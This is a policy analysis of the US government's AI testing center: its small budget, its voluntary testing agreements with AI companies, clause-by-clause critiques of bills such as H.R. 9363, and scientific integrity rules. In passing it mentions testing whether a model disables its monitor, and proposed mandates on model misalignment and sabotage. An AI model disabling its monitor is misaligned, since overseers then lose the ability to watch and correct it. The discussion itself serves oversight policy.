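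Britain made a similar move openly in July 2026. When Andy Burnham's new government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), its *Machinery of Government changes* announced that responsibility for the UK institute would pass to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The institute's chief technology officer already advised the prime minister on AI.

Members of the House of Lords could therefore question a minister about a published decision. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that one of them, Lionel Tarassenko, worried about lost momentum because a reorganization takes about a year, or "three generations of frontier AI models". The British move could still make the institute more cautious about embarrassing the prime minister, but at least the public knows who supervises it.

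### Why sources disagree about the budgets

For fiscal 2026, the statement accompanying NIST's spending law assigned "no less than" $55 million to the agency's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for work through the center, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* shows. The statement set no minimum for the center, so a manager who disliked its work could perhaps give it $7 million and spend the rest on other AI research without violating the instructions. Agencies need the appropriations committees' approval to reduce a listed program, but it is unclear what counts as a reduction when Congress has set only a maximum.

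The center had the same ceiling in fiscal 2024. FedScoop reported that Congress gave NIST up to $10 million that year to set up the center and cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%. The center received another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) calls this money an investment, Representative Haley Stevens called it a one-time grant, and Transformer calls it a loan. If it is a loan, repayments will leave less for testing in later years.

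The fund's money was also meant to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems before using them. That work is useful, and some of the tools would serve other studies too, but it gives the center a reason to focus on what government buyers need to know.

The UK AI Security Institute's *About* page lists a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. At about $1.33 to the pound, the budget is $88 million, or 8.8 times the center's $10 million appropriation, which is roughly consistent with the Associated Press's figure of one-eighth. Transformer also counts half of the fund's $10 million, which brings the center's 2026 total to about $15 million and the ratio to "almost six". The Associated Press and Transformer agree fairly well about British spending but differ over what to count as American spending.

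| | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Regular annual funding | Up to $10 million | £66 million, or about $88 million |
| Total for 2026, as Transformer counts it | About $15 million | Almost six times as much |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Testing by spring 2026 | More than 40 evaluations | More than 30 models |

The higher American number in the last row comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and the British one comes from DSIT's annual report. The difference doesn't show that the center accomplishes more with fewer resources, because testers can evaluate one model several times, and an evaluation can take days or months.

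Britain has also announced its funding further ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 review assigned the institute £240 million, which would be £60 million a year over four years. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports £120 million for the institute in the October 2026 package. How much this widens the gap depends on how many years the money covers and how much of it is new.

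### What $10 million buys

A few extra assignments can occupy most of the center's staff, so it could stop studying a subject even without a ban. A simple budget illustrates how quickly this could happen. Its total is the real ceiling for fiscal 2026, but the other figures are invented.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total budget | $10 million |
| Computing, contractors and secure facilities | $2.5 million |
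| Staff, at $250,000 each including overheads | 30 people |
| Staff who manage, write guidance or deal with companies | 10 people |
| Testers | 20 people, or 240 person-months a year |
| One thorough evaluation (five testers for four months) | 20 person-months |
| Evaluations per year | 12 |

Suppose an official gives the center a task that needs five testers for a year. In the invented budget, this would use 60 person-months and displace three of the year's 12 evaluations. The center took on a similar kind of task in March 2026, when it agreed to help GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, evaluate AI models. That work includes providing tools, advising on benchmarks and testing models in federal offices.

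If evaluations take less work than this, the center can do more of them, but the purchasing task still displaces the same share. NIST reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about 24 a year since the first testing agreements in August 2024. At that rate, with 20 testers, each evaluation would take about ten person-months, and a purchasing task that occupies five testers would displace six of the 24. In general, a task that occupies *m* of *N* testers displaces *m*/*N* of the work, so the same task would displace 25% of this center's work but 5% of the work at an institute with 100 testers.

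If the administration then assigned ten more testers to Chinese models, only five would remain for everything else. Those five could complete three thorough evaluations a year, and the study of disabled monitors would compete with work on biological weapons and hacking for one of those three slots. Each assignment might be sensible on its own, and most would pass the opposite-answer test. But an official could block the monitoring study just by giving the center enough other useful work.

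Temporary money offers only limited relief. If half of the fund's $10 million pays for extra testers this year, the center will have to let them go or cut something else when the money runs out. A drop from $15 million to $10 million would cut the budget by a third. Permanent experts are hard to recruit with temporary funding, so managers may prefer to spend it on computing and contractors. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored legislation on the center, said in January 2026 that it probably needed close to $100 million a year.

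A larger budget would reduce this problem but might not make the center more independent. The center could still lose the money the following year, and its testers would still need companies to give them access to the models.

### What is public about the testing agreements

The center announced its first two voluntary testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the center would receive "major new models" before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies to research how to measure and reduce risks. The center planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

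Both companies had renegotiated their agreements by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. According to NIST's announcement that day, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some tests may be held in classified facilities.

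Neither announcement explains how a company can withdraw, how much notice it must give, or whether it can object to a report before publication. Because no law requires the companies to take part, they can presumably leave or decline to renew. A company could also limit testing without leaving, by delivering a model two days before release instead of six weeks before. This would comply with a promise of early access but prevent any long test.

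The Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reports that on 11 May the link led to an error message and later to the center's site. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the missing page described plans for government scientists to look for security flaws and risks of military misuse.

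NIST's version of the announcement is still available, so the deletion concealed little about the agreements' general purpose. The deletion may have been part of a clumsy website reorganization. But readers can't see the agreements, so they can't check whether the terms changed at the same time or whether any company asked for the removal.

### Do testers avoid unwelcome questions?

The CDC's officials gave up lawful gun research because they feared losing money. AI testers could likewise give up research because they fear losing access. The loss, *L*, would be the chance to examine a company's next models before release, which could be worth much more than any single study. A small budget makes the loss worse. If 20 testers wait a month for a late model and have nothing else ready, the center loses 20 person-months, as much as one thorough evaluation takes in the invented budget.

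The politicians who oversee an institute may add to the pressure. In June 2026, a British minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Once ministers have presented access as a national achievement, losing it would embarrass them as well as the testers.

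However, companies have reasons to keep cooperating. A firm that refused testing while its four main competitors accepted it would invite questions from customers and legislators, and possibly a law making the tests compulsory. Government testers can also find flaws that the company would rather fix before criminals exploit them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that the company doesn't consider it a threat. The request may equally mean that the center hasn't asked anything very difficult of the company.

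The UK institute's record is the strongest evidence against widespread avoidance. It depends on the same companies, yet it published a report based on two years of tests, including work on cyber, chemical and biological risks, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It has also found vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic then listed in their safety documents. But a flaw that a company can fix before release may be good publicity for both sides, so a finding that should delay the release by six months would be a harder test of the relationship.

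The center has published no recent reports devoted to American models. It may be avoiding reports that could upset the companies, but the White House's instructions and the reported halt in June could explain the gap just as well. The lack of a separate report on OpenAI's gpt-oss doesn't settle the question. The center could test that model without permission, but it depends on OpenAI for access to unreleased models, so it could still have feared the company's reaction.

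British experience with xAI's Grok is also ambiguous. Arguing for mandatory testing, the MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that the UK institute's testing before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images (Hansard). This could be a case of avoidance only if the institute failed to look for the problem. It might instead have warned xAI and had no power to delay the release.

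Government researchers may soon depend on AI companies for resources as well as access. Under the plan Britain announced in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Their help could make much better research possible, but it would also give them some influence over a field that examines whether their models help people make biological weapons. As in Holman and Bruner's model, the companies could get favourable results without asking for them, by supporting projects whose methods they preferred.

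No government AI tester appears to have said publicly that they dropped a question for fear of losing access to a company's models, and few would say so while they still needed the company's cooperation. An auditor could interview testers confidentially, as Kempner and her colleagues did with university researchers. The auditor could also compare the tests they proposed for downloadable models with those they proposed for models that needed a company's consent. If testers regularly left the same awkward questions out of the second group and couldn't give a technical reason, that would be good evidence that they were avoiding those questions to protect their access.

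## Proposed laws for the US center, clause by clause

The US center depends on the commerce secretary and the White House in large part because it has no founding law. In 2026, members of Congress drafted at least four texts that would give it one. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, has advanced furthest. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later, 29 to 0.

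### The version the committee approved

Before approving Obernolte's bill, committee members replaced its whole text with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which he had also written, and then adopted three amendments by Democrats. According to the House Science Committee's *Opening Statement*, the substitute made "conforming and technical changes". It also softened one of the center's duties, dropped another and added a rule on publications.

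The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. The American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists seven co-sponsors, two of them Democrats, and no action after the committee's vote. In August, Modern Action, a site that explains bills to the public, still listed that vote as the latest action. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

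They may want to change it when they do. In September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relayed a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate AI safety bill. Two months later, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). George Whitesides, a co-chair of the caucus, wrote one of the three amendments to H.R. 9363.

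The bill would give the body its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and take "Super Intelligence" back out of the title.

### Leadership and security as purposes

The first draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have required the center to "Ensure continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation, which no testing laboratory could do. Under the substitute, the center would only have to "Support activities to ensure continued leadership", which is more realistic. Good testing supports leadership because it helps companies find flaws before their customers do, and because other countries may adopt tests that Americans designed.

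The clause could still affect what the center reports. Suppose its testers find that a leading American model is easier to hijack than a Chinese rival. Publishing the result would push the company to fix the flaw but would also cost it sales. An official who wanted to withhold the report could argue that releasing it would damage American leadership. A flattering report would not face that objection. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence stating that leadership is never a reason to delay, change or withhold a finding.

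The center's other main purpose is to measure risks, "including national security risks and economic security risks". This resembles the Coburn amendment, which allowed political science grants only for projects that promoted national security or economic interests. But H.R. 9363 doesn't require each project to be certified, and the word "including" leaves room for other risks. A worrying result would also fulfill the purpose of measuring risks as well as a reassuring one. The leadership clause is closer to Coburn's wording because it gives the center something to promote. It would also last five years, while the Coburn amendment lasted ten months.

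The wording is tighter in the most important part of the bill, which requires the director to set up voluntary agreements with companies. Tests under those agreements must concern risks to national or economic security, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Whitesides's change, the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), added AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, but only "as considered practicable and appropriate". The other two adopted amendments concern testing standards, one covering AI agents that act on a user's behalf and the other covering research on explaining how models reach their answers.

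Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed adding "Model misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), "Model sabotage" and risks to children in her *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), but she withdrew it. Neither the substitute nor the three adopted amendments contain the word "safety".

A team could probably still justify testing whether a model disables its monitor by calling this a cybersecurity risk, but it would have more trouble justifying research on whether an unreleased chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers. That exclusion is a choice of priorities, because it passes the opposite-answer test and other agencies can work on child safety.

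"Economic security" is a bigger problem because the bill doesn't define it. It could mean protecting the economy from AI systems that fail or help criminals. It could also mean protecting American AI companies from foreign competition, in which case a damaging report about one of those companies might count as a threat. Congress could define the term as serious economic harm caused by an AI system. It could also restore misalignment and sabotage to the list, so that no director could claim they fall outside the mandate.

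### American and foreign models

The bill would require the center to evaluate advanced systems from the United States as well as those from a "foreign adversary", a term that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This improves on the White House's 2025 instructions, which called for published evaluations only of Chinese models.

However, a director could publish ten reports on Chinese models, keep every American result private, and still comply. The center must also compare American and adversary systems on "key" milestones that the director chooses. Letting an expert choose makes sense because any milestone Congress wrote into law in 2026 would soon be out of date. But the choice could determine who appears to be ahead, much as DeepSeek's V3.1 looked weak compared with GPT-5 but fairly strong compared with gpt-oss. The center could guard against this by announcing the milestones and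 models before it runs the tests, and by publishing American and foreign results in the same form.

The word "foreign" in the same clause could repeat a bias in the center's earlier propaganda tests, which covered only the Chinese government's claims. The center must assess security flaws in any AI system, but "malign" activity only if it is foreign. If Congress replaced "malign" foreign activity with covert influence by any government, the center would also have to look for covert influence by the US government.

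The list doesn't include models from friendly countries. Foushee's amendment would have let the director add any other country. This gap matters less because the director may evaluate "any relevant" system anyway.

### Publication at the director's discretion

Under the bill's "Optional publication" clause, the director "may" release evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". The director needs some discretion to keep attack methods secret. But the clause also lets the director withhold a result that is safe to publish but embarrasses a company or the government, without giving a reason or even disclosing that the test took place. Because the commerce secretary could dismiss the director at any time, the secretary would effectively have the final decision.

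The bill is also unclear about which evaluations the clause covers. The clause mentions the general duty to evaluate American and foreign systems, but not the separate provision on voluntary agreements. A test of an unreleased American model under such an agreement could fall under either provision. When Congress permits one thing and doesn't mention a related one, lawyers often infer that it meant to exclude the other. A cautious official might therefore conclude that the center may not publish its tests of unreleased models, which outsiders are least able to repeat.

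The "Integrity" clause added by the substitute is a good reply to this argument. It requires the center's publications to go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories. It refers to publications about any evaluation in the director's list of duties, including evaluations under voluntary agreements, and Congress would be unlikely to regulate publications it meant to forbid. Congress could still settle the question by adding a few words to the publication clause.

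The review could help, because scientists outside the center might catch mistakes or object if a political appointee rewrote a conclusion. But it could also delay publication. Several AI documents reportedly got stuck at NIST around the change of administration, and the bill sets no deadline for the review. The bill also lets the director decide how far the review is "practicable and appropriate".

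A better clause would require the center to publish each test's verdict within, say, three weeks of finishing the test, unless the director gives Congress a written reason for withholding it. The center would also have to state how many tests it had run.

The House Science Committee adopted another possible remedy, an amendment by Foushee to a separate bill, the Workforce for AI Trust Act. The amendment would let NIST pay universities and nonprofits to do independent research and testing on AI risks. Their researchers could publish without the center director's approval if their grants guaranteed that right. They would still need companies' permission to test unreleased models, so they could check the center's work on public models but not replace its work on unreleased ones.

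### What companies could keep secret

Under H.R. 9363, the center could not publish any information "shared with or provided to the Director by a covered entity" without that entity's consent. A covered entity is an organization able to develop or evaluate advanced AI systems. The information would also be exempt from public requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act.

Companies understandably want this, since a competitor or a hacker would value the details of a model's safeguards. It is unclear whether the clause also covers what the testers discover.

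On the narrow reading, the center doesn't need a company's consent to publish a score, because the company provides only the model and the center produces the score. Similarly, a patient provides a blood sample, but the laboratory produces the cholesterol reading. The bill also lets the director publish evaluations of American systems and doesn't mention consent there, which would be odd if companies could veto the results.

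On the broad reading, a result reveals something about a confidential model and exists only because the company supplied the model. A transcript is an even harder case than a score, because every word of the model's answers comes from the company's software. Companies' lawyers could also point out that the publication clause doesn't mention tests under voluntary agreements, and argue that Congress meant to leave those to the companies.

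| Information | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Company's description of its safeguards | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Company's own test results | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Transcripts of the center's tests on an unreleased model | Probably no consent needed | Consent needed |
| The center's scores for an unreleased model | No consent needed | Consent needed |
| The center's scores for a model anyone can download | No consent needed | No consent needed |

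The narrow reading fits the words better, but a court might never have to choose between the two readings. An official who publishes a score over a company's objection risks a lawsuit and losing access to the company's next model. The official may also be at personal risk, because under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority can lose their jobs and spend up to a year in prison. Few officials would take that risk for one report. The CDC avoided gun research that its own officials considered lawful, and the center could likewise end up asking companies for consent that the law doesn't require.

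Companies would then decide which results the public saw. Most would agree to release a good score, and some would refuse to release a bad one. This kind of selective release can make a true failure rate of 30% look like 12.5%. The veto also wouldn't cover Chinese models with public weights, which the center can test without asking anyone. Readers would therefore see the failures of Chinese models in detail, but mainly the successes of unreleased American ones. The rule is worded neutrally, but in practice it would fail the opposite-answer test.

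Congress could fix the clause by stating that results the center produces are not information provided by a company. The center could still give the company two weeks to identify any trade secrets or details of attacks in a draft before removing them, but the company would have no right to have the score removed.

### Consultation before standards appear

The original bill would have required the director to consult AI developers before publishing any standards, guidelines or best practices. Developers know which measurements are practical, and a voluntary standard is useless if they can't follow it. But the bill didn't require the director to consult any other group outside government. A company that learned of a demanding test early could have argued for a weaker one before its critics had seen the draft.

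The substitute dropped this duty. The director must now "seek to consult" the private sector, including small businesses, academics and nonprofits, on all of the center's work. Developers keep a specific role only in a research program on measuring AI systems' abilities. This is much fairer, but the director still decides whom it is "appropriate" to consult, and companies with large policy teams will probably respond more often than small university departments. The usual remedy is to post every draft for public comment, as NIST did with its draft on uplift in November, and to publish the comments.

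Obernolte's substitute also removed the center's duty to publish the standards. NIST's laboratories would develop them with the center's support, and presumably publish them too.

Consultation inside the government is stricter. The director "shall consult" the White House science adviser, three cabinet secretaries and members of the intelligence community in carrying out any of the listed duties. This makes sense for planning tests of biological or cyber risks, but it would also give the White House a legal reason to comment on a draft report. The commerce secretary would, however, have to include information about these consultations in an annual report to Congress, which is more than anyone publishes about the informal reporting line that began in 2026. The bill would protect findings better if it limited this consultation to priorities and methods.

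### A director without a term

H.R. 9363 would require the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months of enactment, which would end the vacancy that began when Chris Fall resigned in July. The director would need suitable experience, but the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal, so another removal like that of Collin Burns would be just as lawful.

Supporters of this arrangement can say that an elected government is responsible for the center and must be able to replace a poor manager quickly. But the bill lets the director decide what to test, which milestones to use and what to publish, and that much discretion makes it more important who can dismiss the director. Congress could set a term that runs past the next presidential election and allow dismissal only for stated causes. A weaker version would require only that the secretary send Congress written reasons,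 which would make it harder to hide a dismissal over an unwelcome finding.

Two lesser provisions also affect the director's position. One would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. That might have helped in June, when the center's tests apparently had little effect on the decision about Anthropic's models. The bill gives the director no similar right to send assessments to Congress, and the annual report comes from the secretary. The other provision would let the secretary commission a study on moving the center out of NIST. Such a move would distance the center from an agency with a long scientific tradition.

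### $20 million and five years

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the center's current ceiling. Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient" at the committee meeting, according to Roll Call, and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. Babin, the chairman, also supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill.

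Caution about the sum is reasonable, but the bill also requires the center to test American and foreign systems, help develop standards, find out whether companies follow them, and track AI progress at home and abroad. In the invented budget from earlier, $20 million would pay for about 24 thorough evaluations a year if the center did nothing else new. A director who couldn't afford all these duties could choose to neglect the tests of American models. Congress could reserve a share of the budget for those tests, or rank the duties so that the director cuts standards work first.

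The center could employ only 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove this cap but withdrew it too. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, withdrew one on funding and "reimbursement of loans", which suggests that Transformer was right to call the center's money from the Technology Modernization Fund a loan.

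The section would expire five years after enactment. Congress often puts an expiry date in laws about new technology so that it has to reconsider them, and five years is a long time in AI. The center would face renewal votes much less often than the CDC's gun research, which faces one every year. But it would probably become more cautious as the expiry date approached, particularly about findings that could upset a member of the committee that had to renew it.

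Expiry wouldn't necessarily close the center, since NIST could keep running it under its general authority, as it does now. But expiry would end the legal duty to test American systems and the protection for companies' information. The center's legal basis could also end before the bill's funding authorization does. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the legal basis would end in December 2031, three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money. Congress could make the confidentiality rules permanent and ask the Government Accountability Office to review the center's independence in the fourth year, so that members had some evidence before they voted on renewal.

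### Three other proposals

The main Senate proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), led by Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. They adapted an earlier version to the current administration, and the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) mentions the center's "pro-innovation rebranding". The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, with Obernolte as co-sponsor. The broadest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

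| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | American Leadership in AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | House committee approved it, 25 June | Introduced in the Senate, 26 February | Published for comment in June | Introduced in the House, 27 April |
| Main purpose | Measure risks; support US leadership | Help develop voluntary best practices | Ensure US leadership; speed up secure adoption | Ensure US leadership in evaluating AI, including its safety |
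| Security focus | National and economic security | Cyber and weapons risks among 17 functions | National security among 27 duties | One concern among several |
| Foreign comparison | Adversaries | Not required | "Competitors" | Not required |
| Publishing results | Director may publish | Director may release "aggregated, deidentified information" | Summaries of outside audits required | No specific clause |
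| Company information | Consent needed | Company decides what is confidential | Consent needed | No consent clause |
| Outside consultation | Companies, academics, nonprofits | Mixed consortium, at least quarterly | Meetings twice a year | Mixed consortium |
| Center's director | Secretary appoints; no term | No separate post | Secretary appoints; no term | NIST's director or a deputy |
| Money authorized | $20 million a year, 2027–32 | No sum for the center | $100 million a year, 2027–29, plus fees | $10 million, 2027 only |
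| Expiry | 5 years | None for the center | 3 years | 6 years |

The Senate bill would give companies the most control. Each company would decide which of its own information was confidential, and only the company and the center could see that information, not the White House or the public. The center could announce that three of ten models had failed a test but perhaps not which three, so a hospital choosing a model would learn little. Readers would still get an accurate failure rate if the center counted every test, which the optional reports under H.R. 9363 wouldn't guarantee.

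The Great American AI Act draft has the same consent clause as H.R. 9363, but the public would depend less on the center for information about risks. Developers of frontier models would have to publish assessments of catastrophic risks when they released a model, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation for knowingly misleading statements. Private auditors licensed by the center would check the largest companies. The center would have to publish summaries of the auditors' findings, but not its own test results.

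That draft would also let the center charge fees to large developers and spend them without waiting for Congress. The center would set the fees by a formal rule, limited to its costs, and a company couldn't stop paying because it disliked a report. This avoids the danger in Holman and Bruner's model, where the company chose whom to support. The center might still want to keep the companies large and profitable, but fees would make it less vulnerable to an angry appropriations committee.

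One weakness of the draft is that it directs the center to look for security flaws caused by adopting a "foreign competitor's" systems, but not American ones. Another is that it defines "foreign adversary" but mostly refers to competitors, which could include Britain or France. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and the Democratic commission that Lieu and Foushee help chair did not support it, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). FedScoop described the draft in June as a request for feedback before formal introduction.

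Lieu's bill has the best purpose and integrity clauses. Its stated purpose is American leadership in evaluating the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI, so a report that exposed an unsafe American model would directly serve it. The bill also applies a 2007 law meant to stop agencies from suppressing or distorting their scientists' findings, and it would let staff and the public report violations anonymously. But it has the smallest budget and doesn't require the center to publish anything. If Congress combined Lieu's purpose and integrity clauses with the funding in the Great American AI Act draft, the result would be better than any of the four proposals.

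### A flawed law or none

Supporters of H.R. 9363 can reply that most of these faults already exist. The secretary can dismiss the director today, officials can withhold any report, and nobody has guaranteed the center's budget. MeriTalk points out that the center's name and mission statement changed between administrations, and a statute would at least make such changes harder. It would also create a legal duty to test American models, which staff could cite if a director told them to stop.

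Nearly all the clauses that could skew results would codify powers that officials already have. A law would not guarantee the center's survival, since the Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding while its statute was still in force. But a secretary could no longer abolish the center simply by announcing it. That protection and the duty to test American models would make the bill worth passing, even at $20 million a year.

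The consent clause is different because it could reduce the center's freedom to publish. In 2024, the center and the UK institute published joint tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI without any such statute. The companies may well have agreed to publication, and their contracts may already give them a say. But officials can renegotiate a contract, as they did in 2026. If Congress gave companies a legal veto over publishing results, a future director who wanted to publish more would have to persuade Congress as well as the companies.

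The argument for confidentiality is that companies might limit testing or withdraw if they feared that bad scores would become public. The government would then lose its private warning about dangerous models, which may matter more than a public report. Suppose five companies take part and one would leave if it lost its veto over results. Without the veto, the public would get honest results on four companies instead of flattering results on five, but officials would know less about the fifth, which might have the most to hide.

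However, companies signed agreements with the center in 2024 and 2026 without a statutory veto, and the Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. H.R. 9363 would also bar any government from regulating companies using the information they provide. Many companies may value that protection more than control over a score. Lieu's bill includes it without the consent clause, so Obernolte has put his name to both approaches. No company has yet had to decide whether to stay under either bill, so nobody can be sure how many would leave.

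The case for secrecy is therefore strong for information companies hand over, but much weaker for the center's own findings. One additional sentence in the bill would separate the two. If the bill lapses in January, its sponsors can add that sentence without a vote before reintroducing it.

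## Safeguards for research independence and how they have held

Many of the protections missing from the bills for the US center, such as a fixed term for the director or a firm duty to publish, exist at other federal bodies, some of which have had them for decades. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has tested nearly all of these protections, and the Supreme Court has struck down one of the strongest.

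### Scientific integrity policies

Scientific integrity policies are agency rules meant to stop managers and political appointees from altering or suppressing research findings. Congress began to require such protections in 2007, while NASA's inspector general was still investigating the agency's press office. Many agencies wrote their first policies under President Obama, according to *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026), a review for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists. In 2023, government experts recommended a common framework, and agencies strengthened their rules to fit it.

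NIST adopted its version in March 2024, and it covered the US center. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) allowed political appointees to set research priorities but said they should not use this power to suppress findings. It required timely clearance of drafts and banned "censorship, unreasonable delay, and suppression" of results, so a manager who left an unwelcome draft unread for months would have broken the rules.

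Such rules help only if somebody reports a breach. GAO's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) examined four health agencies, including the CDC and NIH, and found that none had procedures defining political interference or explaining how to report it. The agencies identified no formal internal complaints of political interference from 2010 through 2021. But employees at three of them told GAO, in interviews or through a confidential hotline, that they had seen what they considered interference. Some hadn't reported it because they feared retaliation, and others because they didn't know how or assumed their leaders already knew.

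GAO reported what employees perceived, so some of these incidents may have been ordinary disagreements. But an agency with no complaints may still have a problem, and the same is true of the US center, where former officials have spoken to reporters only anonymously.

The health department accepted GAO's advice. By October 2024, the CDC, NIH and the Food and Drug Administration had adopted policies that defined political interference. Training went more slowly. The department launched an optional course in January 2025, and by March, 433 of the four agencies' roughly 50,000 employees had taken it. NIH's new policy lasted about six months. The agency rescinded it at the end of March, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *One Year in, the Anti-Science Agenda of the Trump Administration Is Evident*.

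### "Gold standard science"

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an order that replaced much of this system. *Restoring Gold Standard Science* sets out nine standards for federal research. Research should, for example, be reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest. Many scientists objected to how the order enforces these standards, though few would dispute its aims.

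Until they wrote new integrity policies, agencies had to go back to those of 19 January 2021, the day before Trump's first term ended. Each agency head had to put a "senior appointee" in charge of judging alleged violations. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline. The order allows no other process for judging violations unless a law requires one.

Supporters see the order as a response to the "reproducibility crisis", the failure of many published results to hold up when other scientists repeat the work. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, the free-market think tank CEI welcomes it as a "sea-change". The order also gives examples of distortion under President Biden. It says that the CDC accepted edits from a teachers' union in its guidance on reopening schools, and that the fisheries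 service relied on a forecast for whales that the service itself believed was "very likely" wrong. If the account of the CDC is right, a group with a stake in the answer changed what the government told parents, and anyone who objects to NASA's edits on the ozone hole should object to that too.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defends oversight by appointees as democratic, arguing that those "appointed to represent the people" should help direct research that taxpayers fund (quoted in Daniel, 2025, *‘Gold Standard Science’ Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*). This is a good argument for letting appointees choose research topics, but a much weaker one for letting them judge whether a scientist has interpreted the results correctly.

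The order has had some good effects. Daniel reports that most agencies' plans continued existing practices, but NIH was considering no longer having managers approve the scientific content of papers. Managers would check only whether a paper complied with policy and regulations.

FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, notes that the order does not address preventing political interference before findings come out. At NASA, an independent inspector general investigated the officials accused of interfering, who included political appointees. Under the order, another political appointee would normally handle such a complaint. David Michaels, a public health professor, warned in E&E News' *Trump’s science guidelines could amplify climate skeptics* of a chilling effect if scientists think they can lose their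 jobs over an interpretation their boss dislikes.

There is some evidence that officials have applied the standards selectively. Maryam Zaringhalam, a former Biden science official, told Daniel that the Energy Department had skipped its regular peer review for a report that played down the damage from greenhouse gases. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 574 "attacks on science" by the end of April 2026, 247 of them after the order. But the group opposes the order, and its count can't show how many of them the order caused.

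Some agencies still had protection after going back to older rules. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, reinstated its 2012 policy, according to STM's *Agencies start to release ‘Gold Standard Science’ approaches*. NIST's older policy was weaker than the one it replaced. When Barbati-Dajches reviewed it in May 2026, it was vague about who enforced it and did not explain what would happen after a complaint. A month later, officials reportedly told the US center to pause its public reports. Staff who considered this a violation would have had little idea how to challenge it.

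In August 2026, the Commerce Department issued new rules, *Scientific Integrity* (2026). Under them, the secretary chooses an integrity officer, who reports to the deputy secretary. Bureaus such as NIST may handle complaints under their own procedures if these fit the department's rules. SPARC's *GSS Policy Brief* (2025) had reported that NIST was updating its program. Where a bureau has no procedure, the integrity officer picks the five members of the investigating committee and makes the final decision. The department's definitions and investigation procedures do not mention political interference.

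The rules contain some useful protections. Under the department's procedure, complaints about people who work directly for the secretary or deputy secretary go to the inspector general. The definition of falsification includes "omitting data or results" so that the research record is inaccurate. A tester might use that clause against a report that left out a model's failures, but the clause would be harder to use if officials withheld the whole report.

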